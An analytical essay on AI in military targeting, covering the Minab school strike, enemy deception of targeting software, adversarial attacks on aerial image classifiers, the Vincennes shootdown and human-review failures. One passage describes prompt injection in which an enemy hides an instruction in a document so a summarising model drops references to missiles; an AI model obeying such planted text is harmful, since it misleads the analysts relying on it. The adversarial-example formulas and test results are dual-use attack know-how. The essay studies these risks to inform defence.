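The study also examines a different mistake, in which a model chooses to attack an object that the simulation defines as civilian. The officer with the transport plane doesn't know what the target contains, and none of the four measures captures whether a model believed a false report or ignored a true one.

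Testers could measure how well a model handles claims about who is aboard by giving it the file on the same plane many times, with an announcement about prisoners that is true in some runs and false in others. They would vary who made the announcement, how many websites had copied it, and whether the file included its date. Then they would count how often the model's summary repeated a false claim as fact and how often it left out a true one. A model that always wrote "prisoners reported aboard, unconfirmed" would do well on both counts but might still be of little help to the officer, so the testers would also need to check whether it could tell a well-supported claim from an unsupported one.

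### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In March, UN and Iranian officials reported at least 168 deaths, including over 100 children under 12. A later UN mission reported 157 deaths. American investigators have reportedly counted 123 children among the dead.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's parallel armed force, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall appeared between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. American target records still listed the building as part of a military facility.

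The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times afterwards, but none of them updated the database. The note was a true contents claim, made by the attacker's own side seven years before it was needed.

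The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Some of the American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, and the US Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

The military lacked a way to get the analyst's observation into the record that everyone else relied on. Press reports often attribute the strike to old images, and the New York Times reported that the ones in use were seven years old. But images from about 2019 would have shown the wall, if Amnesty's dates are right, and the analyst wrote the note that year. So the images may have been good enough for one person to see that something had changed.

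#### What the AI did

Maven was in use that day, and Claude was reportedly part of it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* relays Bloomberg's reporting that Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human being had made the final decision. He is probably right, but this was his opinion, not a finding. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said much the same about human decisions in June and added that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played.

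Palantir, which builds Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The former officials in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) broadly agree. They think the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do and the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

Software that works as intended can still recommend a school as a target if its records describe the site as a naval facility. On that account, the error was in the data, and an officer using a paper file could have made it too. This is the best-supported part of the story. Military Times reports that sources who had heard preliminary findings told CNN that the military's Central Command drew up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

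Palantir's statement doesn't address speed, however. With fewer targets on the first day, the staff might have had time to look at a recent picture of each. Software that proposes targets faster than people can check them contributes to an error even if every proposal matches the database. That argument is plausible but harder to prove, because someone would have to establish when the school went on the list and who looked at it after that.

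American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them in this way. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs.

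More software might have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts want software to automatically compare the target database with public sources such as Google Maps, and a person to investigate every mismatch. That check suits a school, which stays in one place and is known to parents and neighbours, but it would do little to detect prisoners on a plane.

#### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon opened an investigation into the Iran school strike in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. That month, members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

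In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the unreleased review blamed flawed and outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and too much reliance on Palantir's system. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) covered the same story, but its headline overstates the evidence, because AI was one of several causes the officials named and the Pentagon itself had announced nothing. By late November, nine months after the strike, the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings.

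Three questions that matter most for AI-assisted targeting are still open: whether the software chose the site or passed on an old entry, whether anyone vetted it, and whether anyone who could have acted on a warning received one other than the 2019 note.

### How an enemy could use the same weak points

An enemy can plant false information about a ship's cargo without breaking into a classified network. The chatbot in the ship case mixed secret intercepts with open-source information, which anybody can publish. A government could forge a shipping document and leave it where an analyst's tools would find it, to get the United States to board a Chinese ship, or publish a manifest listing harmless cargo to protect a real shipment. Either would take little knowledge of the software beyond a reasonable guess that some tool would read the page.

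Public information can expose a target, but it can also mislead the attacker. In September, Anthropic said it had stopped an actor linked to Iran who was using Claude to build targeting material on the US Navy. Schuler describes a set of programs that could identify and track American ships from public information, including transponder identifiers and commercial satellite images. Such a system depends on what ships broadcast and what websites publish, so whoever controls the broadcasts could mislead it.

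A language model that reads documents is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the enemy hides an instruction in a document's text that the model may obey as though it came from the analyst. If the model obeys an instruction to leave references to missiles out of any summary, the analyst is much less likely to notice the omission than something odd in the summary.

If a tool scores a claim by the number of reports that repeat it, an enemy ministry can easily raise the score of its own claim by giving the same statement to a neutral embassy and a dozen friendly websites.

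An enemy can exploit out-of-date records without making a false statement. If an army learns from the pattern of strikes that its opponent's database is ten years old, it can store missiles in a building that the database still lists as a school. It could also hold prisoners in a disused barracks that the database still lists as active, and let the opponent bomb them. That would break the duty to keep prisoners out of danger, but the bombing side would have killed its own people because its records were out of date.

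Telling the software to ignore enemy statements and unverified public posts would exclude the forged manifest and the dozen websites, but it would also exclude a true announcement that sixty prisoners are on a plane. Such an announcement usually comes from the enemy as an unverified public post.

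## How decoys, markings and altered images mislead a classifier

Even if an army's software ignores every enemy statement, it still depends on what the army's cameras record, which the enemy partly controls. The enemy chooses a ship's paint, its markings and what stands on its deck, and can choose them to mislead the other side's image classifier.

### What a classifier learns and what its score means

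Developers train an image classifier on thousands of pictures that people have labelled, for example as "frigate", "cargo ship" or "hospital ship". For each picture, the program calculates one score per category. The training procedure then calculates the loss, which measures how far the scores were from favouring the right label, and slightly adjusts the program's internal settings to reduce it. After enough rounds, the right category usually gets the highest score, even for new pictures, provided they resemble the training pictures.

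A classifier learns to recognise hospital ships from labelled pictures rather than from a definition. It picks up whatever visual patterns separate those ships from the others in the pictures, which might be the red cross, the white hull or the calm harbours where people tend to photograph hospital ships. If it relies on the harbour, it may fail in the open sea. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

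A final step converts the numbers into scores that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each number and divides each result by the total. If the numbers are 4 for "hospital ship", 1 for "cargo ship" and 0 for "frigate", the results are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and "hospital ship" scores 54.6 ÷ 58.3, or 0.94. This score only compares the three categories with each other, so it is not the probability that the label is right, and a photograph of a lighthouse could score 0.94 for "hospital ship".

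Developers calibrate a classifier's scores by testing it on known objects and correcting the scores to match the results. Even then, the scores are reliable only for the mix of objects in the test. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of medical lorries "medical", but also 5% of other lorries. If half the lorries in the test are medical, 95% of the "medical" labels are right. On a road where one lorry in twenty is medical, 2,000 lorries include 100 medical ones and 1,900 others. The classifier labels 95 from each group "medical", so only half the labels are right, with the same software. An enemy can lower that share further by painting red crosses on its supply lorries.

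### Decoys and concealment

A decoy is an object made to look like a target. In November 2026, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) described cheap inflatable aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems, some of them from China. Brüggmann's *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) reports that China is supplying more and more of them and that they are meant to lure Ukrainian drones. Russian forces have also begun to set up mock air-defence positions beside roads in occupied territory, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026). Miller's *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (2026) explains that the aim is apparently to make a drone's software mistake a mannequin for a soldier.

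Some decoys are meant to be easy to find. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes dummy weapons that Russian troops left in plain view near real ones they had hidden much better. A drone crew that has found one launcher in a field has less reason to keep searching the field. A radio call can also be a decoy. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls that the first job in a Ukrainian command post in Pokrovsk in January 2025 was to make a fake radio call, because the Russians were listening.

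Some of the explosive boats that Yemen's Houthi movement has sent against merchant ships in the Red Sea had dummies on board, according to Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*. Dummies can make an uncrewed boat look like a crewed fishing boat. A gunner who held fire because fishermen seemed to be aboard would have believed a false claim about who was on the boat, even though nobody had stated it.

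Concealment hides the features that a classifier depends on. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle, then tested it on 303 photographs of real vehicles under foliage, netting, or covers designed to hide them from several kinds of sensor. Its average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects and naming them correctly, fell from 86.6 to 56.8. The vehicles were close to the camera and still easy to see, so the main difficulty was telling one type from another. This weakness could also endanger protected people, because a medical unit that covers its ambulances with netting may also cover the red crosses.

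The best-known example of concealment apparently aimed at software is the car tyres that Russia laid on its bombers. A satellite photographed them on a Tu-95 at Engels air base in August 2023, and DroneXL (2024) reported up to 20 tyres on each wing at Olenya air base. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings give many computer vision models "difficulty identifying that that's a plane", according to The Defense Post. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats her remark as confirmation of the purpose. But Moore was interpreting another country's tactic, and SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* notes that Russia has not explained it.

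It is also unclear how well the tyres work. The magazine Defense Express, quoted by RBC-Ukraine, argued that a model can learn to recognise covered planes, and that Ukraine had already hit tyre-covered Tu-22M3 bombers at Olenya. Those hits are weak evidence that tyres fail to fool a classifier, because a weapon that flies to fixed coordinates or is steered by a person doesn't need one. The tyres also failed to protect planes in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, but that is weak evidence for the same reason.

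### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. Ordinary camouflage imitates a background, while an adversarial example exploits the model's own calculations. The idea fits in one line:

> Choose δ to make L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is the original picture, f is the classifier, y is the correct label and L is the loss, which measures the classifier's error. The attacker looks for the change, δ, that most increases the loss without exceeding the size limit, ε. In training, developers keep the pictures fixed and adjust the classifier's settings to reduce the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the settings fixed and adjusts the picture to increase it. With a small limit, a person may see no difference between the two pictures because each pixel changes only slightly, but the effects on the classifier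 add up across many pixels. With a printed patch, the limit is on area, so the attacker may change the colours completely but only inside a small square.

That formula rewards any mistake. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, t, such as "hospital ship", has to solve a different problem:

> Choose δ to make L(f(x + δ), t) as small as possible, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This is usually harder, because the picture has to end up in one chosen category and not just leave the correct one.

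Researchers first made adversarial examples by changing the pixels in a file, and later printed them. In one well-known experiment, stickers on a stop sign made a traffic-sign classifier read it as a speed limit sign. Fooling a classifier is harder with overhead images, because the camera is far away and its angle changes. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patches on a car's roof with patches on the ground around it. In edited images, the ground patches cut the detector's confidence by 85.5% on average, against 72.6% for the roof patches. But in outdoor tests that they credit to Du and colleagues (2022), filmed from about 40 metres up, the roof patches worked better. Confidence fell to between 20% and 34% of its usual level with a printed patch on the roof, but only to between 43% and 75% with patches on the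 ground. Results from edited images are therefore a poor guide to which placement will work better outdoors.

### Recent experiments on aerial images

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, repainted whole vehicles instead of adding a patch. With funding from the US Army Research Laboratory, they used an image generator to colour each car like its surroundings and make it harder for a detector to find. On 728 aerial pictures from New Zealand, one detector's average precision dropped from 98.3 to 18.3 when the colours matched the ground beside the car, and to 27.5 when they matched something typical of the scene, such as trees in a car park.

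The altered pictures also misled models the team had not used to design them. Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, fell from 96.3% to about 11% accuracy at identifying whether a picture contained a vehicle. An army that uses a language model to double-check its image detector could therefore get the same wrong answer from both.

All those figures come from edited images. For a physical test, the team projected the camouflage onto 3D-printed model cars and photographed them with a phone. The detector's confidence clearly dropped, but projecting a pattern onto a model in a laboratory is very different from painting a lorry that a drone will film.

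Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, restricted their design to colours that a particular printer could reproduce. They tested two-metre roof decals in a simulated city, with the camera almost directly overhead. With the camera at 19 to 30 metres, the decal made one model lose the vehicle in 69% of cases, but at 50 to 63 metres it did so in under 4%. Much of the pattern is fine detail, which the camera blurs at greater heights.

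The team then printed the decals, stuck them on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed the models from scaled-down distances. The decal never worked in 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, whereas the simulation had suggested a success rate of about 12%. If the true rate were 12%, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7% of the time, so this doesn't prove that printing ruins the attack. The team says only that the rate is probably below 13.3%. The decal did work in one photograph taken from closer than the simulated range.

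The same experiments included plain decals with no attack pattern, a control that many researchers leave out. Against object detectors, the plain decals accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the apparent effect. Some published success rates may therefore mostly measure the effect of putting any large sticker on a roof.

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), which does not use aerial images, also finds that adversarial patches are less effective when printed. Digital patches cut one detector's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55, but with the same patches printed, confidence was 0.88.

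### Vanishing and looking protected

All these aerial experiments test ways to make a vehicle harder to detect. That would help an army hide a missile launcher, but it would do little for the transport plane in the invented case, which radar is already tracking. To stop the officer from firing, the enemy would have to make the software output a specific wrong label, such as "medical aircraft".

Reifschneider tested whether an attacker could hide hostile boats from a detector or make it label them as a harmless type, using pictures like those a shore camera would record. Three detectors found the undisguised boats 91% to 96% of the time. Patches added digitally to the hull hid a boat in 18% to 29% of attempts when the attacker knew the model or a close relative of it, and in 5% to 8% when the attacker knew only a different kind of model. None of the 420 attempts to make a detector label a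 boat as a harmless type succeeded.

This result is encouraging but limited. The 420 attempts reused a few dozen pictures, so they are weaker evidence than 420 different boats would be, and nobody put a patch on a real hull. Reifschneider also cites an earlier experiment in which Shapira and colleagues used the same kind of objective to make a detector call a car a bus. They succeeded in more than 90% of trials, both digital and physical. The results probably differ because of the pictures, the detectors or the limits on the patch. An army that wants to know how easily its own system would label a warship as a hospital ship will have to test that system.

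An enemy can mislead a targeting system more easily with a false marking or a real disguise. Painting a red cross on a fuselage requires no knowledge of the classifier, and the cross can also fool human observers. Some Houthi attacks used actual fishing boats, so a camera system that labeled one "fishing boat" would have been correct. In cases like this, or that of a false hospital ship like the Tachibana Maru, the mistake comes when someone assumes that a correct label for the exterior also describes who or what is aboard. Better image recognition would not prevent that mistake.

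### What the defences cost

The most direct defence is to train the model on altered images. Stein and colleagues used an image generator to add camouflage to their training pictures, and average precision on vehicles with real camouflage rose from 56.8 to 69.9, with no loss on uncamouflaged ones. That made up less than half of the drop camouflage had caused. For covers designed against several kinds of sensor, the extra training lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9. The score rose to 76.5 only after the team gave the generator 14 examples based on real covers. Developers therefore need examples of a new trick, and they often get them only after the enemy has used it.

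Training on false markings may even do harm. If developers add pictures of lorries that carried ammunition under a red cross and label them "military", the classifier will give less weight to the red cross on a real ambulance.

Another defence is to compare several types of sensor. If a radar tracks a boat that the camera system doesn't report, an alarm can go off, which catches most attempts to avoid detection by the camera system. It misses disguised boats, because the camera system still reports them, but not as hostile. Reifschneider therefore tested whether boats moved as their labels suggested, by adding simulated attack runs to recorded tracks of real vessels off the American coast. A limit based on how fast recreational boats normally approach flagged 94% to 95% of the attacks in which a boat labelled "recreational" headed straight for the protected site at 15 to 20 knots.

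Combined with a limit on speed, this check also flagged 4.9% of harmless approaches overall and 12.3% of those by recreational boats. A port with 200 recreational approaches a day would therefore get about 25 false alarms a day from them. An attacker who stayed below both limits would escape detection, but would need at least half an hour to cover the last six nautical miles, which would give someone time to go and look at the boat.

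Additional sensors also have weaknesses. A thermal camera may show that an inflatable tank has no warm engine, unless the enemy has put a heater inside. Models that classify radar images are also vulnerable, and *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates physical attacks on them. Every extra sensor also has to observe the same object in the time available. Checking how a target moves would not help verify a claim about prisoners, because a transport plane carrying sixty prisoners flies much like one carrying missiles.

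Designers can also let the software output "unknown" when the highest score is low or the object looks unlike anything in its training pictures. Reifschneider's checks, for example, return no result when the track is too short or when there is no normal pattern of movement for the camera's label. This shows uncertainty that a forced guess would hide, but it won't catch a good adversarial example, which can get a very high score.

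The drawback of letting the software return "unknown" depends on what happens next. If the plane stays on the target list, a real red cross that is dirty or badly lit doesn't protect the people aboard. If the plane comes off the list, the enemy only has to make its targets confusing, which is easier than making them look protected. If the question goes to the officer, it uses up some of the nine minutes, and the officer may have no more information than the software had.

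### What the outside can show about the inside

A classifier that sees only the outside of a ship or aircraft cannot confirm who is inside, and more training data would not solve this. To teach a program to recognise planes carrying prisoners, developers would need pictures in which those planes looked different from other planes. If a program gave a score of 0.9 for "prisoners aboard", the score would reflect something that coincided with prisoner flights in its training pictures, such as a particular airfield.

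Images can still test parts of the enemy's claim about who is aboard a plane. They may show that a red cross on the fuselage was not there the day before, or that an aircraft said to hold 300 prisoners has room for only 50. But a plane with enough room for the claimed number of prisoners may have none aboard.

A program that counts people could have found the Laconia survivors in their lifeboats, but not the Italian prisoners while they were still inside the ship.

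## Why human review may not catch the error

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. People are supposed to catch the mistakes that targeting software makes, but here the crew misread the ship's air-defence system, Aegis, which had tracked the plane accurately from take-off.

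### What the ship recorded and what the crew reported

The Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for four minutes when the Airbus took off from an airfield shared by airliners and Iran's air force. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Under standing instructions, American crews labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had that label before anyone knew anything else about it.

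Investigators later compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) shows that the two differed widely.

| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported to the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity signal | A civilian transponder code throughout | A military code that Iranian F-14s used |
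| Altitude | A steady climb, from 900 feet to more than 13,000 | A rapid descent |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide civilian air corridor, 3 or 4 miles off its centre | Off its route and moving into an attack position |

The military code came from a single brief signal. The operator had aimed his receiver at Bandar Abbas and had not moved it to follow the plane, so he probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced that the plane was an F-14. The signal never came back, and one officer suggested that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, but the crew kept the F-14 label.

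The altitude error is harder to explain. A petty officer kept reporting, eventually shouting, that the plane was descending while his console showed it climbing. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the investigation, thought the most likely explanation was what the medical experts called "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that a fighter is attacking may reject the data that don't fit and misread the rest. The officer advising the captain passed the reports on without looking at his own console, which also showed the climb. He later said he had "no reason to doubt" the people giving them. Three other crew members supported the story of a descent, though perhaps not independently.

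The captain was busy with the gunboats, and the large screens he was watching could not show altitude in real time. Seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. He knew about the plane for roughly four of those minutes and had less than one to decide.

Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because a plane at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had initially told the public that the plane was diving and outside its corridor.

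### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong output or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the Vincennes as its example of aversion to automation, saying that Aegis correctly identified an airliner but the crew rejected the output. The investigation doesn't quite support that. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and the officer advising the captain never rejected the altitude reading, because he relied on a colleague's account of the display and didn't look at it himself. That mistake is just as possible with an AI decision-support system.

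Kahn and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on people training to be officers. They showed 236 US Army cadets at West Point ten aircraft each and gave them either seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. The cadets then usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022.

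On the easier pictures, where a careful look was enough, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and the civilians in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Military education may explain the gap, but the experiment can't establish that because the cadets weren't assigned to West Point at random.

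Kahn and colleagues report much higher rates for the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. They conclude that people discount correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice, but they seem to have counted everyone who didn't switch answers as having rejected the advice. The cadet figure is based on 516 trials, which is about how many trials would have paired an easy picture with any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 pictures × 4 of the 9 conditions = 524). Many of those "rejections" were therefore probably cadets who already had the right answer and heard the AI agree. When a claim about prisoners is true, what matters is how often people dismiss correct information that contradicts them, and this experiment doesn't provide that rate.

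Better evidence of distrust comes from outside the military. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed data from 643 workers who answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the chatbot's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The stronger of the two chatbots did better alone than workers did with its help. Answering a quiz is very different from identifying aircraft, and both chatbots are now old. Still, people can disregard good information through distrust as easily as they can accept bad information through trust.

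### Adding reviewers who see the same thing

If one reviewer can miss an error, an obvious remedy is to add more reviewers. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, using a drone-surveillance task in virtual reality, partly in poor light to make it harder. An AI gave the operators a cue on each decision, and judging by the overall results, about one cue in six was wrong. The researchers combined the operators' individual answers into simulated teams that decided by majority vote.

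When the cue was right, teams of two were correct 91.7% of the time and teams of eight 99.0%. When it was wrong, teams of two were correct 46.5% of the time and teams of eight 42.6%, both worse than a coin toss. A vote cancels out mistakes that people make for different reasons, but a shared wrong cue pushes everyone the same way. The operators' confidence did little to reveal the problem, since even those who felt very sure were right only about 58% of the time. Members of these teams never talked to each other, and real colleagues might have argued, but on the Vincennes talking spread the mistake.

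Kong and colleagues describe the same weakness mathematically. Suppose a person and an AI are equally well informed, and λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Each opinion should then get a weight of 1/(1 + λ). That weight is 1 when they share no evidence and falls to 1/2 when they share all of it, because the second opinion then adds no information.

A reviewer who ignores the overlap counts the shared evidence twice. Suppose the officer in the invented case has to decide whether the plane is carrying cargo or prisoners, and starts with even odds. A photograph of crates favours cargo by 4 to 1. The exchange office then reports that an exchange is due today, which favours prisoners by 8 to 1. Together they make prisoners twice as likely as cargo. But if the officer treats the software's reading of the photograph and his own look at it as separate evidence, he becomes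 falsely certain, with odds of 16 to 1 for cargo, even though his look added no new information. After the exchange office's report, he would still think cargo twice as likely as prisoners.

On this model, a more capable AI can make a reviewer less accurate if the reviewer trusts it fully, shares more than half of its evidence, and ignores the overlap. Some distrust can then protect against this. Because the overlap was small, Kong and colleagues could not tell from their data how much the workers double-counted. This part of the argument therefore rests mainly on theory and on earlier research into how people combine information.

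### Speed, workload and a single score

Laboratory tests leave out much of what makes review hard in war. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that tests of AI models reveal little about how people use them under stress and time pressure within a chain of command. The cadets, for instance, earned course credit for a survey of about 12 minutes and were in no danger. The results probably understate the errors a tired crew would make.

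A system's good record can also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people followed wrong advice from automation more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved two hundred correct labels this week has little reason to study the next one, especially with thirty more waiting.

A single confidence figure makes it easier still to skip the check. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust, and outside the laboratory it usually would be. But in the experiment the label gave no information about whether a particular piece of advice was right. The cadets were responding to a claim about reliability that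 they could not check, and an officer who sees "0.9" beside a crate is in the same position.

Armed forces already use casualty estimates and cut-off values for civilian deaths. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) worries that AI tools will push commanders further towards treating a legal and moral judgement as a calculation. One advantage of an estimate is that others can inspect it later.

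Reviewers are least likely to notice errors that fit what they already believe. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl gives the example of software that looks for threats in the way people walk and flags a disabled civilian. An operator who also finds the movement suspicious will take the flag as confirmation. Greipl thinks requiring people to take time over such outputs may help but is unlikely to be enough.

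### When reviewers expect a lie

The Airbus's transponder code correctly marked it as a civilian flight all along. Crowe did not think knowing this should have changed the captain's mind. He argued that an attacker might send a civilian code as camouflage, or no code at all. He also dismissed the plane's position in the corridor, because an attacker "would probably prefer to be in an air corridor" if that confused the target.

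Each point is reasonable by itself, but together they leave an airliner with almost no way to show that it is civilian. Crowe wrote that the captain could suspect the plane "until proved otherwise" and that the proof never came. A reply to the ship's repeated radio warnings might have counted as proof, though an attacker could have replied too. The crew treated the plane's course towards the ship as a sign of attack, but the Vincennes had manoeuvred to within a mile of the air corridor's centreline, so any airliner on that route would have been heading roughly towards it.

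The danger Crowe described was real, because a captain who believed every civilian signal would eventually have lost a ship. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and the navy had then made it clear to commanders that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them first.

A warning that the enemy lies can have the same effect on the officer with the transport plane. If the screen marks the ministry's post "enemy statement, unverified", the officer may reasonably give it less weight. The warning becomes a problem when it also changes how he interprets everything else, so that he takes a bus beside the hangar and the ministry's list of names as parts of the deception. If the prisoners are real, even their own government's confirmation of the exchange might then fail to convince him. Kahn and colleagues did not test warnings of this kind, but their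 cadets changed their answers about half as often when the adviser came with a label suggesting it was unproven, so the effect is at least plausible.

### The dispute over the human in the loop

American officials usually answer worries about AI in targeting by saying that a person, the "human in the loop", makes the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has confirmed that it uses AI in several ways and said that humans make the final decisions on strikes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. President Trump told Time magazine that he wouldn't let AI make lethal decisions, Good Morning America (2026) reports. Under the US Army's targeting manual, cited by Global Security Review, commanders keep final approval. Global Security Review also describes analysts checking the intelligence and lawyers reviewing it before commanders decide. Task & Purpose quotes David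 Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, as saying the critical distinction is whether AI supports or controls the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

At a hearing of the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026, critics told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The witnesses included staff of Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Dorsey had already criticised the assumption that errors in decision-support systems matter less because a person will correct them. Just Security adds that operators often can't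 see how a system reached its recommendation or tell when it is unreliable.

The officials and their critics are partly answering different questions. The officials are describing who has authority and who is to blame, and as far as anyone knows they are right. But a person also decided to fire at flight 655, and probably at the school in Minab. Guaranteeing that a person decides makes someone responsible for an error but doesn't make anyone more likely to notice it, and the critics have the stronger case on that point.

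They disagree less with some lawmakers than with the Pentagon. The Pentagon's main directive in this area deals with autonomous weapons, so the House version of the annual defence bill would also require guidelines for AI that recommends targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A bipartisan bill introduced in July would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI (Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026)). Human Rights Watch (2026) wants states to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until there are rules.

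The July proposal comes closest to addressing the problem, but whether a source is AI is the wrong test. The outdated record of the Minab school was in an ordinary database that people maintained by hand. A commander who checked the software's recommendation against that database would have met the requirement and found that the two agreed. A moratorium would prevent the software's mistakes, but it would also lose whatever the software catches and leave the outdated database in place.

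### What a reviewer needs

Review adds information only if the reviewer can see something that the system, or the person reporting from it, did not use. On the Vincennes, a glance at another console would have been enough, because the error was in the reporting. The frigate USS Sides was also tracking the plane from about 18 miles away, and its data later helped confirm that the plane had been climbing normally. It also helps if reviewers write down their judgement before they see the label, as the cadets did. An officer can't do this if the software's boxes are already drawn on the image when it opens.

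Time helps if someone uses it to get new evidence. The captain had only 20 or 30 seconds between hearing that the plane was descending and making his decision, which was enough for his adviser to read one number but not to reconsider what the plane was. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship had more time and used it to go back to the intelligence behind the chatbot's report.

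The reviewer must also be able to stop the attack. The officer on the Vincennes who mentioned a commercial aircraft was right, but his remark did not oblige anyone to check. A rule that such a doubt suspends the launch until someone reads the altitude aloud from the console would have added a few seconds. If the plane is a fighter, that delay could get people killed, so commanders have to decide in advance how long a doubt may hold up a launch.

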